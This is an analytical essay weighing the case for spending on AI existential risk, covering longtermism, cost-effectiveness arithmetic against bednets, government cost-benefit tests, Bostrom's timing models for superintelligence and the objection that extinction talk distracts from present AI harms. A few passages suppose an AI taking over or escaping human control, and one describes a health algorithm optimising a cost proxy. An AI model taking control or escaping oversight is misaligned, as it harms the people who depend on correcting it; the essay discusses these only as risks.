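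In their 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that if we trusted any of the extinction estimates, it should be the superforecasters', because trained forecasters usually do better than specialists. The results don't support that preference, and the specialists did better on the four AI questions, though that is a small sample.

This doesn't make the experts right about extinction. The Institute found almost no correlation between people's short-run accuracy and the probability they gave to an existential catastrophe. This is unsurprising, because predicting a maths result requires knowing how fast models are improving, while predicting extinction also requires knowing whether those models will have dangerous goals and how people will respond. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had warned that forecasters in this field get feedback slowly and lack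 good short-term proxies for the long-term outcome.

Better forecasts of AI progress should still affect how people judge the risk. Anyone who thought extinction unlikely mainly because powerful AI was a century away now has much less reason to think so. But the sceptics in the 2023 study already expected powerful AI by 2100, so a gold medal in 2025 shouldn't have changed their minds much. The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030.

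### Pandemic preparedness before 2020

Before 2020, a government that prepared for a pandemic was also spending money on something that might not happen for decades. Pandemics did have precedents, since influenza had killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919, and SARS, a relative of the Covid virus, had reached more than two dozen countries in 2003. But a severe pandemic was unlikely in any one year. If the annual chance was 2%, a politician had a 92% chance of not seeing one during a four-year term, while the chance of at least one in 30 years was about 45%.

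Nobody could have given a reliable probability for Covid-19, a pandemic caused by a new coronavirus that spread before people felt ill. Governments didn't need one to justify storing masks or funding vaccine research that would help against many viruses, because those measures would probably have been worth the money whether the yearly risk of a pandemic was 0.5% or 5%. Requiring a reliable probability before acting would have meant rejecting these measures, which would have been a serious mistake.

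Acting on an uncertain warning can also do harm, so Covid alone is not a fair test of the objection. In 1976 the American government feared that a swine flu found at an army base would cause a pandemic like that of 1918. It vaccinated more than 40 million people, but the epidemic never came, and officials stopped the programme after reports that some of those vaccinated had developed a paralysing nerve disorder.

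Narayanan and Kapoor could accept all of this, since a store of masks is useful across a wide range of estimates and takes away nobody's freedom. Safety research and independent tests of new models are similar. Banning more capable AI is closer to closing schools in 2018 because of a virus that nobody had found, and it needs much better evidence than an average of guesses. Waiting is safer with pandemics, though, because governments can still close schools after a virus appears. If people could lose control of an AI system before they noticed anything wrong, waiting for better evidence would be much more dangerous.

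## What longtermism adds to the case

Longtermists prioritize the long-term future because they believe that future people count morally, that there may be very many of them, and that people alive today can affect whether those people exist and how their lives go.

An EA Forum post, *strong longtermism is simply correct*, defends the first premise with a standard example. If you leave broken glass on the ground and a child steps on it, it hardly matters whether the child is alive now or lives a hundred years from now. The second premise depends mostly on how long humanity could last. If it lasts as long as a typical mammal species, it has more than 200,000 years left, and the Earth should stay habitable for about a billion years. The third premise is clearly true of some choices, since careless storage of nuclear waste could poison people thousands of years from now.

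Strong longtermism goes much further. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill define it as a view about the most important decisions people face today, such as how a society spends its money or which career a graduate picks. On this view, any option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future. They suggest the far future begins about a century from now. A finance minister who put 1% of her budget into protecting future generations could be a longtermist, but a strong longtermist would judge the whole budget mainly by its effects after 2126.

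MacAskill, Greaves and Thornley (2021), in *The moral case for long-term thinking*, add that people are morally required to help the far future, because the benefits are large and the personal sacrifice is comparatively small. Greaves and MacAskill deny that this could excuse atrocities, a concern that Émile Torres, a critic of the movement, has raised forcefully. They think serious moral prohibitions hold even when the stakes are high, and that there is almost always another way to get the same long-term benefit.

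Both forms of longtermism differ from worrying about existential risk. "Long-term" describes what a catastrophe would destroy, but the catastrophe itself could come within a few years, as Zabel feared. A longtermist may also have other priorities. *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025) includes both supporters and critics of the view, and some contributors consider much more than extinction. One chapter, as summarized in the *Summary thread* about the book, argues that animals may matter most because they will far outnumber people. Ord's chapter compares preventing catastrophes with projects such as speeding up progress or improving humanity's values. He finds that simply reaching each milestone a year earlier has trouble competing, because its value doesn't grow with the length of humanity's future.

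### The argument from astronomical value

The philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the survivors' descendants might have a billion years ahead of them. He expected most people to think the opposite.

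Bostrom put numbers on this thought in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). If the Earth can support a billion people for a billion years, and each lives for about a century, there will be 10¹⁶ lives. Reducing the chance of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is then worth 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 100 million lives. He estimated that there could be at least 10⁵² lives if future minds run on computers throughout the reachable universe. Even if that estimate had only a 1% chance of being right, he wrote, cutting the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth 10²⁰ lives. His own figures give 10³⁰. An error of a factor of ten billion makes no difference to his conclusion, which is a reason to be wary of reasoning with numbers this large.

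Bostrom concluded from these figures that people acting for the good of humanity as a whole should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He called this rule of thumb "maxipok" and offered it as a guide to priorities, not an absolute principle.

Greaves and MacAskill use three estimates of the expected number of future people: 10²⁴, 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁴. The lowest, 100 trillion, assumes 10 billion lives per century for a million years and gives no weight to space settlement or conscious machines. The largest possibility that a person takes at all seriously tends to dominate an expected number, so they included the lower estimates to keep their case from depending entirely on such scenarios. A 50% chance of no future people only halves the 100 trillion estimate, while a 1% chance of a trillion people per century for 100 million years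 makes it about 100 times larger. Greaves and Tarsney, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, a chapter of the 2025 book, call 10¹⁶ a typical lower-end estimate.

### A $1 billion programme

In a hypothetical example, a $1 billion programme cuts the chance of human extinction by 1 in 100,000, and 100 trillion future people are at stake. The programme saves 1 billion expected lives (100 trillion ÷ 100,000), at $1 each. The same money spent on bednets, at about $5,500 per life, would save about 180,000 lives.

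| Future people at stake | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 billion | 100,000 | $10,000 |
| 1 trillion | 10 million | $100 |
| 100 trillion | 1 billion | $1 |
| 10¹⁸ | 10 trillion | a hundredth of a cent |
| 10²⁴ | 10¹⁹ | a hundred-millionth of a cent |

The programme is as cost-effective as bednets if there will be about 18 billion future people, which is less than two centuries' worth at 10 billion per century. So the comparison doesn't require humanity to settle the galaxy. It depends much more on whether $1 billion would reduce the risk by 1 in 100,000.

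That figure comes from Greaves and MacAskill, who assumed at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe over the coming century, well below the 5% median in the surveys they cited. They estimated that $1 billion of careful spending would remove at least 1% of that risk, but acknowledged that no hard quantitative evidence supports estimates of this kind. If the risk were only 0.001% and the money removed only 0.001% of it, the programme would save 10,000 lives at $100,000 each, and bednets would be a far better buy. They call that combination of assumptions unreasonable but admit that this is contentious.

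The comparison depends heavily on a guess about how many people will live in the future. On its most cautious estimate, 100 trillion, "The Case for Strong Longtermism" implies that $100 spent on finding the remaining large asteroids saves 0.00003 lives, $100 spent on preparing for pandemics saves 0.02, and $100 spent on AI safety saves 100. The same amount spent on bednets saves 0.025. On that estimate, AI is the only one of the three risks for which new spending beats bednets, and its figure has the least evidence behind it.

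They also considered the neglect of AI safety crucial to their argument. When they wrote, Open Philanthropy was spending under $30 million a year on the field. Funding has since grown many times over, but even if each dollar now did a hundredth as much good, the programme in the example would cost $100 per life.

### People who might never exist

On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway. If humanity dies out, the 100 trillion people never exist, so extinction isn't worse for them, and the programme's billion lives no longer count. The remaining harm is mainly to people already alive, and *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* still rates it as vast.

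Greaves and MacAskill accept that the case for preventing extinction may depend on rejecting such views, but reply that an AI catastrophe might leave a large population behind. A dictator could use superintelligence to take over the world, then hand control to a system that would enforce his ideology for as long as civilisation lasted. Preventing this would improve the lives of a population that will exist either way. This is a good reply for anyone who fears permanent tyranny, but it replaces extinction with a different catastrophe. It is also weaker if the AI itself takes over, because the population might then consist almost entirely of machines, and nobody knows whether they could suffer.

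A person-affecting critic could add that preventing the tyranny would change which people exist, so nobody would be better off for it. Greaves and MacAskill answer that climate policy has the same effect. It changes where people live and work, and therefore who has children with whom, so different policies lead to different people being alive in 2200. None of those people could complain that a bad policy had made them worse off, yet governments clearly have reason to spare them a ruined climate. This is a convincing reason to care how well future people live, whoever they are, but not to make sure there are trillions of them. Many people think parents owe a good life to any child they have, without thinking that parents ought to have more children.

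The argument also depends on future lives counting as much as present ones. Greaves and MacAskill concede that it would fail if lives lost even a little value for each year of delay. At 10 billion lives per century, a discount of 1% a year makes the whole future worth about 10 billion present lives. The programme then costs $10,000 per life, making it less cost-effective than bednets. But nearly all moral philosophers reject this sort of discounting. An injury is just as bad whenever it happens, yet at 1% a year a person living in 1,000 years counts for about a twenty-thousandth as much as a person today.

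### Foreseeing distant effects

Greaves and MacAskill accept that most of what people do has no predictable effect after a few centuries, but argue that some outcomes last once they begin. Extinction is the obvious case, and a regime run by an immortal AI might be another. If a donor can predict that a programme will make it more likely that people exist in the year 3000, she doesn't have to predict what they will want.

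A harder problem is that someone trying to improve the far future may be unaware of the considerations that matter most. Greaves and MacAskill imagine longtermists in the Middle Ages, who might have tried to improve the future by spreading Christianity, perhaps violently, and would not have thought of speeding up science. Greaves and MacAskill reply that people can still act reasonably on what they know, and that it would be too pessimistic to think that AI safety work is as likely to backfire as to succeed.

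This confidence looks less justified now that effective altruists are accused of speeding up the race to build AI. Suppose the programme has an even chance of cutting the risk by 3 in 100,000 or raising it by 1 in 100,000. On average it cuts the risk by 1 in 100,000, as in the example. If it could instead raise the risk by 3 in 100,000, the expected benefit is zero however many future people there are. If the possible increase is any larger, the programme is a terrible idea because so many future people could be affected.

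Greaves and MacAskill suggest that a society unsure what to do could pay for research, or invest its money until a good opportunity appeared. Investing might be a reasonable response to the risk of an asteroid impact, but a fund that pays out in a century is no help against a danger that could arrive within ten years.

### Very small chances

Even if the programme works as stipulated, it has a 99.999% chance of making no difference to whether humanity survives. Critics see this as a version of Pascal's mugging. Greaves and MacAskill think this is one of the most plausible ways their argument could fail. They imagine a choice between saving 1,000 people for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble has 1,000 times the expected value, but it seems at least permissible to save the 1,000.

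They doubt that any theory can allow this without creating problems elsewhere. Suppose someone can swap the certain rescue of 1,000 people for a 99.9% chance of rescuing 10,000. That looks like a good swap. Each further swap cuts the remaining chance by a thousandth and multiplies the number of people by ten. After about 28,000 swaps, the chance of saving anybody is below one in a trillion. Anyone who wants to avoid that result has to turn down at least one swap, even though each one lowers the chance only slightly and would save ten times as many people if it succeeded.

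This puzzle is real, but it only weakly supports taking the final gamble, because people may reasonably be more certain that the gamble is foolish than that every swap is wise. Greaves and MacAskill's other reply is better. A cyclist who wears a helmet on a 35-mile ride is guarding against a risk of about one in a million, and people don't consider her fanatical. The programme's figure of 1 in 100,000 is ten times larger. The reply is much weaker for a single donor, as they acknowledge, because a $10,000 gift to the programme would change the risk by only one in ten billion.

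### If the danger never passes

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad grants longtermists their ethics but disputes their arithmetic. If every century of human life has the same value, v, and the same chance of extinction, r, the expected value of the future is v(1 − r)/r. That is 999 centuries' worth of value if r is 0.1%, but only four if r is 20%.

Suppose someone removes a fraction f of this century's risk and leaves later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving the century rises by fr. Survival is worth v for this century plus v(1 − r)/r for all later centuries, which adds up to v/r. The gain is therefore fr × v/r = fv. Even eliminating this century's risk (f = 1) is worth only one more century of human life, because the next century is just as dangerous.

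In the stipulated example, assuming a 20% risk every century and 10 billion lives per century reduces the benefit from 1 billion lives to 500,000, at a cost of $2,000 per life. The programme is still more cost-effective than bednets, but by a factor of less than three, and a modest error in the figure of 1 in 100,000 could reverse the result. In this model, 100 trillion people are at stake only if the risk is about 1 in 10,000 per century. Ord has put the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. Anyone who agrees with him and expects later centuries to be as dangerous can't also assume that there will be 100 trillion future people.

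Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, found a similar problem in Bostrom's "millionth of one percentage point". Existential risk would have to stay below about two in a million per century for humanity to have even that small a chance of lasting a billion years, and many longtermists think it is now roughly 100,000 times higher than that. Thorstad also reworked a published estimate that protection against pandemics would cost $18 to $50 per year of life saved. When he included a 20% existential risk per century from all causes, the cost rose to between $7,100 and $20,000, because people who escape a pandemic may die in some other catastrophe.

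Longtermists can reply that we live in a "time of perils", in which risk is high now but will become very low if humanity survives. If the 20% risk lasts for two centuries and then drops to 0.1%, the programme saves about 80 million lives at $12.50 each. The cost per life rises to about $70 if the risk lasts for ten centuries, and returns to about $2,000 if it lasts for fifty. Thorstad compares this with a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend and should do a great deal to survive it. If she faced the same chance every day for a year, she would almost certainly die whatever she did, so she might as well enjoy herself.

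Thorstad doubts that the danger will pass so soon, because new technology is the main reason to think the present risk is high, and future technology will be more powerful. One economist has used a model to argue that richer societies will spend more on safety, but the model ties risk to consumption, whereas the risks from AI and engineered viruses come from technical progress. Thorstad leaves aside the most important possibility here, that a well-aligned superintelligence could protect humanity from other dangers. If so, getting AI right would be worth far more than a century. But the argument would then also depend on a forecast that safe AI will keep the risk low for thousands of centuries.

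Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, question Parfit's comparison. Extinction destroys 100% of present lives and 100% of future ones. A catastrophe that kills 10% of people destroys less than 10% of future lives only if the population at least partly recovers. If the population stays 10% smaller for good, 10% of future lives are lost, and extinction destroys no more future lives per present death than the smaller catastrophe does. Most of the standard population models they examined don't guarantee a recovery. Europe's population did recover from the Black Death, but in a farming economy where fewer people meant more land for each. Their result doesn't refute longtermism, but it strengthens the case for preventing AI disasters that would kill many people without killing everyone.

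### Stakes and evidence

Longtermism can put AI risk above every other cause, but only for someone who already thinks that AI is dangerous and that safety work reduces the danger. Two donors might agree that 100 trillion future lives are at stake. One accepts the figure of 1 in 100,000 and gives to AI safety. The other thinks superintelligence is a fantasy, expects the programme to change nothing, and gives to pandemic research for the sake of the same future people. Their disagreement is about AI, so they can't settle it by appealing to the value of future people.

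Counting future people greatly lowers the risk reduction the first donor needs to believe in. With 100 trillion people at stake, the programme would match bednets if it cut the risk by 1 in 550 million. No survey or experiment could detect a reduction that small.

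## Whether the case holds without longtermism

Before Zabel, Alexander argued in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* (2022) that people can fear an AI catastrophe for their own sake, without concern for distant generations. He wrote, in wording he called deliberately inflammatory, that AI might kill "you and everyone you know". He complained that effective altruists often began by asking whether people in the year 30,000 matter as much as people today. A listener could get stuck on that question and never consider whether AI is dangerous.

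The journalist Matthew Yglesias made the point with an imaginary parasite in Slow Boring's *What's long-term about "longtermism"?* Suppose that people investigating a bednet programme discovered a new malaria parasite that was very likely to wipe out humanity within our lifetimes. They would have to convince others that the parasite was real and that deadly, but they wouldn't need anyone to adopt the ideas about charity that had led them to investigate bednets. Yglesias thinks the dispute over AI is likewise about facts, since hardly anyone would object to preventing extinction if it were that close.

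Neel Nanda works full-time on AI safety but doesn't hold the moral views that critics usually attribute to the field. He is vaguely sympathetic to person-affecting views and doesn't really identify as a longtermist. In *Post 45* (2022), he argued that the case holds for anyone who believes that AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction in Nanda's lifetime, or that engineered diseases have at least a 0.1% chance. His own estimate for AI was 10–20%. Peter Singer, who has often criticised the movement for paying too much attention to extinction by AI, wrote in *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz* (2026) that controlling AI is no longer a long-term question.

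This argument depends on the danger being large. Karnofsky admitted this in the Cold Takes post *Debating myself on whether extra lives lived are as good as deaths prevented*. He thought AI would be worth focusing on even on modest estimates of how many people it might affect, because the risk was so big and so neglected, but he was less sure about working on very small risks. A donation or a government budget also has to reduce the danger by enough to justify the spending.

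### A cost-benefit test for governments

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley tried to work out what governments should spend on prevention if they care only about their own citizens. Shulman and Thornley want governments to spend much more, but they think the argument from astronomical numbers of future people is the wrong one to offer a democracy, because it would require too much spending.

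If 100 trillion future people are at stake, cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million is worth 100 million lives. If the American government valued each life at $11.8 million, as its transport department did in 2021, it would be willing to pay over $1,000 trillion for that reduction, about ten times what the world produces in a year. Shulman and Thornley also give less absurd examples, such as sealed underground colonies whose residents train to rebuild civilisation. Taxes would have to rise, and Social Security, medical care and parks would lose money. Shulman and Thornley expect a government that tried this to lose the support of most of its citizens.

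Their alternative is the cost-benefit analysis that American agencies already use for rules on pollution and road safety. An agency starts with what people will pay to avoid small risks, or how much extra pay they want for dangerous jobs. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,180 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, the value of a statistical life is $11.8 million, the total they would pay to prevent one expected death.

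Shulman and Thornley rely mostly on Ord for their risk estimates. He put the chance over a century at 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from engineered pandemics, and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. The chance of at least one of these is 1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95), or about 17%. If the risk is the same in every decade, that is 1.85% per decade. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion of the world's fewer than 9 billion people, so an American's chance of dying in one over the next decade is about 1%. This is roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

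Shulman and Thornley then list measures the United States could take over ten years, including developing vaccines in advance, monitoring wastewater for new pathogens, negotiating arms control and funding AI safety research. They expect these measures to cost less than $400 billion in total and to cut the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. In a population of 330 million Americans, a cut of that size would save 181,500 expected lives. At $7 million per life, the bottom of the transport department's range, the benefit is worth $1.27 trillion. They also assume that all the costs come at the start and all the benefits ten years later, discounted by 7% a year. This reduces the benefit to $646 billion, of which about $517 billion goes to Americans who are already alive.

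The package passes the test even if benefits to foreigners and future generations are ignored. With assumptions they find more reasonable (a cut of 0.5 points, $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate), the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

The 0.1 percentage point reduction in risk is the most worrying number. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine a huge set of worlds that fit our evidence, and to agree that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This defence relies on judgement, though the package would have to remove only about a twentieth of the risk they started with.

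The result also depends little on AI. AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the package's cost, and nearly all the rest is for pandemics. By the same calculation, the pandemic measures would be worth the money just for preventing diseases about as bad as Covid, which by one estimate cost the United States $16 trillion. The package could therefore be worth its cost even if the AI research achieved nothing.

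But the AI part can justify its cost by itself. On their cautious assumptions, $10 billion is worth spending if it cuts the risk of a global catastrophe this decade by about 1 in 65,000. Even the tournament superforecasters' 0.38% risk of extinction by 2100, spread evenly, is about 0.05% per decade, and the research would need to remove about 3% of that decade's risk. A government could share the superforecasters' doubts about AI risk and still have good reason to pay for the research.

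### What citizens would pay for future generations

Some projects fail this test but might matter enormously to the far future. Suppose a refuge costs $1 billion, holds 1,000 people and has a 1% chance of being needed. It would save 10 lives in expectation at $100 million each, which is far too expensive to pass. A longtermist might still want it, because 1,000 survivors could be enough to rebuild civilization.

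Shulman and Thornley would leave such projects to citizens' "altruistic willingness to pay", or what people would give up to uphold their moral commitments. There is some precedent for this in the Justice Department's assessment of rules on disabled access, which considered what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year for refuges, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on them. Longtermists could try to persuade people to pay more, but Shulman and Thornley want them to commit to not pushing governments beyond what citizens are willing to pay, partly out of respect for other citizens and partly because a movement that people fear will go too far may end up with no influence.

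They don't think longtermists would lose much by this, because the best measures already pass the test and further measures would overlap with them. In their example, there is a 10% chance that an engineered disease infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Safer research would halve the first number and early detection would halve the second. Either measure alone removes 0.5 percentage points, but adding the other removes only another 0.25. This is a good reason to expect diminishing returns, but their argument is less convincing for AI if the most effective measure is a long and very expensive delay, which a test based on the interests of living people might well reject.

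Ord, whose estimates they had used, didn't accept that longtermism implies excessive sacrifice. Someone can believe that people matter equally whenever they live and still think a government may force its citizens to sacrifice only so much. People who think foreigners matter as much as their neighbours don't usually conclude that the state may take nearly everything they own. Ord added that extinction can seem especially bad for reasons that don't depend on huge numbers, such as that our generation would break a chain of 10,000 generations. He proposed raising spending on existential risks at least a hundredfold, from less than a thousandth of a percent of world output, and perhaps aiming for 1% in the long run.

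Thornley replied that he and Shulman had meant only the argument that starts from the enormous number of good lives the future could contain. He agreed that other longtermist arguments don't overshoot, but he doubted that a government could use them to set a budget. Officials have to decide how much a project must reduce the risk for each $1 billion it costs, and they can't get that figure from the chain of generations.

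Ord seems right that longtermists can consistently accept limits, and Thornley is right that a budget needs a cut-off. Cost-benefit analysis supplies one by putting a price on a life. Officials also need to know how far the money would reduce the risk, and cost-benefit analysis doesn't tell them that.

### The $1 billion programme for people now alive

If only the 8.2 billion or so people now alive count, the $1 billion programme that cuts the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000 saves 82,000 expected lives at about $12,000 each, instead of a billion at $1 each.

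That is still an excellent deal for a government. About 3,400 of those lives are American. At $13 million per statistical life, somewhat above the 2021 figure, they are worth about $44 billion. If the benefit came ten years later and the government discounted it by 7% a year, it would still be worth about $22 billion.

Donors have better alternatives, because they can save lives wherever it is cheapest. Singer reports that donors have given more than $2.6 billion to the charities GiveWell recommends and that GiveWell expects this to save more than 340,000 lives. That is about $7,600 per life, somewhat more than the $5,500 for bednets but less than the programme's cost per life.

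| Who decides, and who counts | Cost of a life saved elsewhere, or its value to the government | Cut in extinction risk that $1 billion must buy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| American government, counting living Americans | $13 million | 1 in 4.4 million |
| Donor, counting everyone alive | $7,600 | 1 in 62,000 |
| Donor, counting everyone alive | $5,500 | 1 in 45,000 |
| Donor, counting 100 trillion future people | $5,500 | 1 in 550 million |

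A donor who cares only about living people therefore needs the programme to be about twice as effective as assumed before it matches bednets. If she counts years of life, it must be a little more effective still, because the average person has about 40 years left, while a child saved from malaria might have 60. That moves the last threshold for living people from 1 in 45,000 to about 1 in 30,000. Some people alive today will also die of other causes before any catastrophe happens, so the case weakens the further away the danger is.

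But 1 in 100,000 may be far too low, since it assumes only a 0.1% risk of catastrophe. If the risk is 5% and the money would still remove a hundredth of it, the reduction is 1 in 2,000. The programme would then cost about $240 per life saved, far less than bednets.

Eli Lifland, a forecaster, made a similar calculation in *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* (2022). He started from an old 80,000 Hours estimate that another $100 million a year could reduce AI risk by 1%. He assumed that this meant a hundredth of a 10% risk and would take 30 years. On those assumptions, $3 billion would save 8 million expected lives, at $375 each. GiveWell's figure was then $4,500 per life. Lifland's very rough figure for animal welfare was the equivalent of $450 per human life, so even these numbers didn't clearly favor AI safety. He thought several of the estimates could be wrong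 by a factor of 10 or 100, and concluded that giving AI safety a strong priority might require caring about future people.

Funding has grown since then, which makes the result less favourable. A commenter on Lifland's post guessed that after the first $1 billion or so, further donations to reduce existential risk would do 10 to 100 times less good. That would raise Lifland's $375 per life to between $3,750 and $37,500, a range that includes the $5,500 figure for bednets. A donor who counts only living people could reasonably choose either, depending on how dangerous she thinks AI is and how much good she thinks another safety grant would do.

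Alexander had doubted that this sort of close call would come up in practice. By his figures, a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the apocalypse was worth 7,000 lives, which good health charities could save for $30 million, and he thought that $30 million could probably buy a much larger reduction in risk. Lifland replied that this wasn't obvious, since $30 million for one in a million is the same rate as $3 billion for one in 10,000. A proposed fund for reducing existential risk hoped to achieve a one-in-10,000 reduction for between $100 million and $1 billion, so it could be as little as three times as cost-effective as the health charities.

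In the discussion under Lifland's post, Alexander said his longtermism amounted to the idea that extinction would be "extra bad, even compared to many billions of deaths". Lifland answered that leaving this out of the pitch is somewhat dishonest if it is a large part of why someone cares. That seems right, but it doesn't apply to Nanda, who says he prioritises people alive now.

Yglesias instead replied that setting priorities here is "a little bit fake". He writes columns about AI when he has something useful to say and gives a tenth of his newsletter's subscription revenue to GiveWell's fund, and neither gets in the way of the other. This is sensible for a columnist, but it doesn't help a foundation with a fixed budget or a graduate who can take only one job.

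### Near-extinction and distant dangers

Someone who counts only people now alive would consider extinction only about 1% worse than Parfit's war that kills 99% of them, since the war would leave 82 million survivors. A longtermist who expects the survivors to rebuild would consider extinction more than 10,000 times worse, if 100 trillion future lives depend on their survival. Nanda says he doesn't much care about the difference, because the collapse of civilisation already seems terrible enough to him.

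Whether one accepts longtermism affects how AI compares with other dangers. Ord put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war over a century at 5%, but the chance that nuclear war causes an existential catastrophe at only 0.1%. A government that wants to save its living citizens should therefore care more about nuclear war, relative to AI, than a longtermist would. Most people seem to start out closer to the government's view, but they change their minds easily. In a survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, 23% of people judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% when researchers prompted people to think about long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than it is today.

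Longtermism differs sharply from the other views when the danger is 200 years away. Nobody alive today would live to see it, so preventing it benefits present people only through their concern for others. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis gives almost the same answer, because it discounts future benefits. At 3% a year, a life worth $13 million today is worth about $35,000 if the government saves it in 200 years, and at 7% it is worth $17. The programme's $44 billion benefit to Americans would shrink to about $120 million at 3%, and the programme would fail the cost-benefit test. A longtermist would count those lives in full, though she might doubt that anyone today knows how to protect them.

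Few people who worry about AI think the danger is that distant. But forecasts can change, as MacAskill pointed out in his reply to Alexander's post. If AI progress slowed and the danger receded, people who had joined the cause only to save themselves might leave, while longtermists would look for the next best way to improve the future.

### A delay that costs living people their lives

The sharpest conflict is over slowing AI down. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers the question from the standpoint of people who already exist. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligence that did what people wanted could cure diseases and reverse ageing. He therefore compares building one to risky heart surgery for a patient who will otherwise die, and rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette.

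In his simplest model, people live another 40 years on average without superintelligence. If superintelligence is built and doesn't kill everyone, each person's risk of death stays at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, and people live another 1,400 years on average. If x is the chance that superintelligence immediately kills everyone, building it now gives people (1 − x) × 1,400 expected years. That is more than 40 unless x is above about 97%.

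On this view, even a very pessimistic person should prefer building superintelligence now to never building it. But this result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

"Now or never" also leaves out the most attractive option, waiting until the technology is safer. When Bostrom includes safety progress, waiting is often better, but usually for less than ten years unless the risk starts very high and falls slowly. If safety hardly improves, waiting may not be worthwhile, because people keep dying while the risk barely falls. In many versions of the model, it is best to develop the system fairly quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before releasing it fully. Researchers would learn fastest during that pause because they would have the actual system to study.

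A longtermist would wait much longer for superintelligence. At the present death rate, about 620 million people would die during a ten-year delay. Suppose superintelligence would have prevented all of those deaths. People who count only those now alive should then accept the delay only if it lowers the risk of extinction by about 7.6 percentage points. If 100 trillion future people are at stake, a reduction of 1 in 160,000 is enough. Both groups could fund the same safety research and still vote differently on a ten-year moratorium.

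MacAskill had also worried that people who heard about AI's importance without caring about future generations might decide that the benefits to themselves were worth a small risk, and try to speed up its development. The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks Bostrom's paper does argue for speeding up, and in *Full speed ahead* he called that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says his models don't by themselves imply any particular policy, but he lists many ways a pause could backfire, such as driving the work into secret military programmes.

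Few people care only about how many years those now alive can expect to live. Bostrom notes that most people would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once, and when he allows for such caution, the optimal wait in his models becomes somewhat longer. A reply in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* suggests that the person-affecting view may be only one part of a more plausible mixed view, and accepts that people also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Someone with those wishes could refuse a 20% risk of killing everyone, even for the prospect of living 1,400 years, without considering trillions of future people.

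## The objection that AI risk distracts from present harms

Someone who cares only about people alive today may still distrust the AI safety movement. AI already harms some of those people, and critics say talk of extinction draws help away from them.

The objection is a causal claim that worry about an AI catastrophe reduces the attention, money, talent or legislation that present harms get. A critic can't prove it by showing that catastrophic risk gets a lot of money, or that present harms get too little, because both could be true even if neither affected the other. We also can't infer much about one of these resources from evidence about another. For example, a year that a researcher spends on catastrophic risk is unavailable for work on present harms, even if newspaper readers can worry about both.

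### The critics and the harms they have in mind

Before ChatGPT was released, some experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* worried that stories about superintelligence might draw attention away from more pressing issues. The objection became a public dispute in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI labs to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

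The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. Timnit Gebru, one of its authors, had lost her job at Google after refusing to take her name off it, according to TIME, and had then founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). She replied to the letter with her co-authors Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell (Fox Business, *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*). Their reply, published by DAIR (2023), said the letter addressed none of the harms AI was already causing: companies exploiting workers and taking other people's data, a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data and answer for what their products do. Mitchell told Reuters, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege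 that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna made a similar case in Scientific American that year. In a June 2023 editorial, the journal Nature called for "serious discussion about actual risks", a call that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes. Nature's editors also thought doomsday talk encouraged countries to race each other and gave technology executives too much influence over regulation.

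*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) cites, among other examples of present harm, the well-documented case of an American health algorithm that referred too few Black patients for extra care. The algorithm used patients' expected costs to judge how much care they needed. Black patients got lower scores because the health system had spent less on them than on other patients who were just as sick. Researchers discovered this by comparing the scores with the patients' health, so they didn't have to predict the future. In a sense this was also a small alignment failure, since the algorithm was built around a stand-in for what its designers wanted. But the remedy was to predict illness instead of cost, which didn't require a theory of superintelligence.

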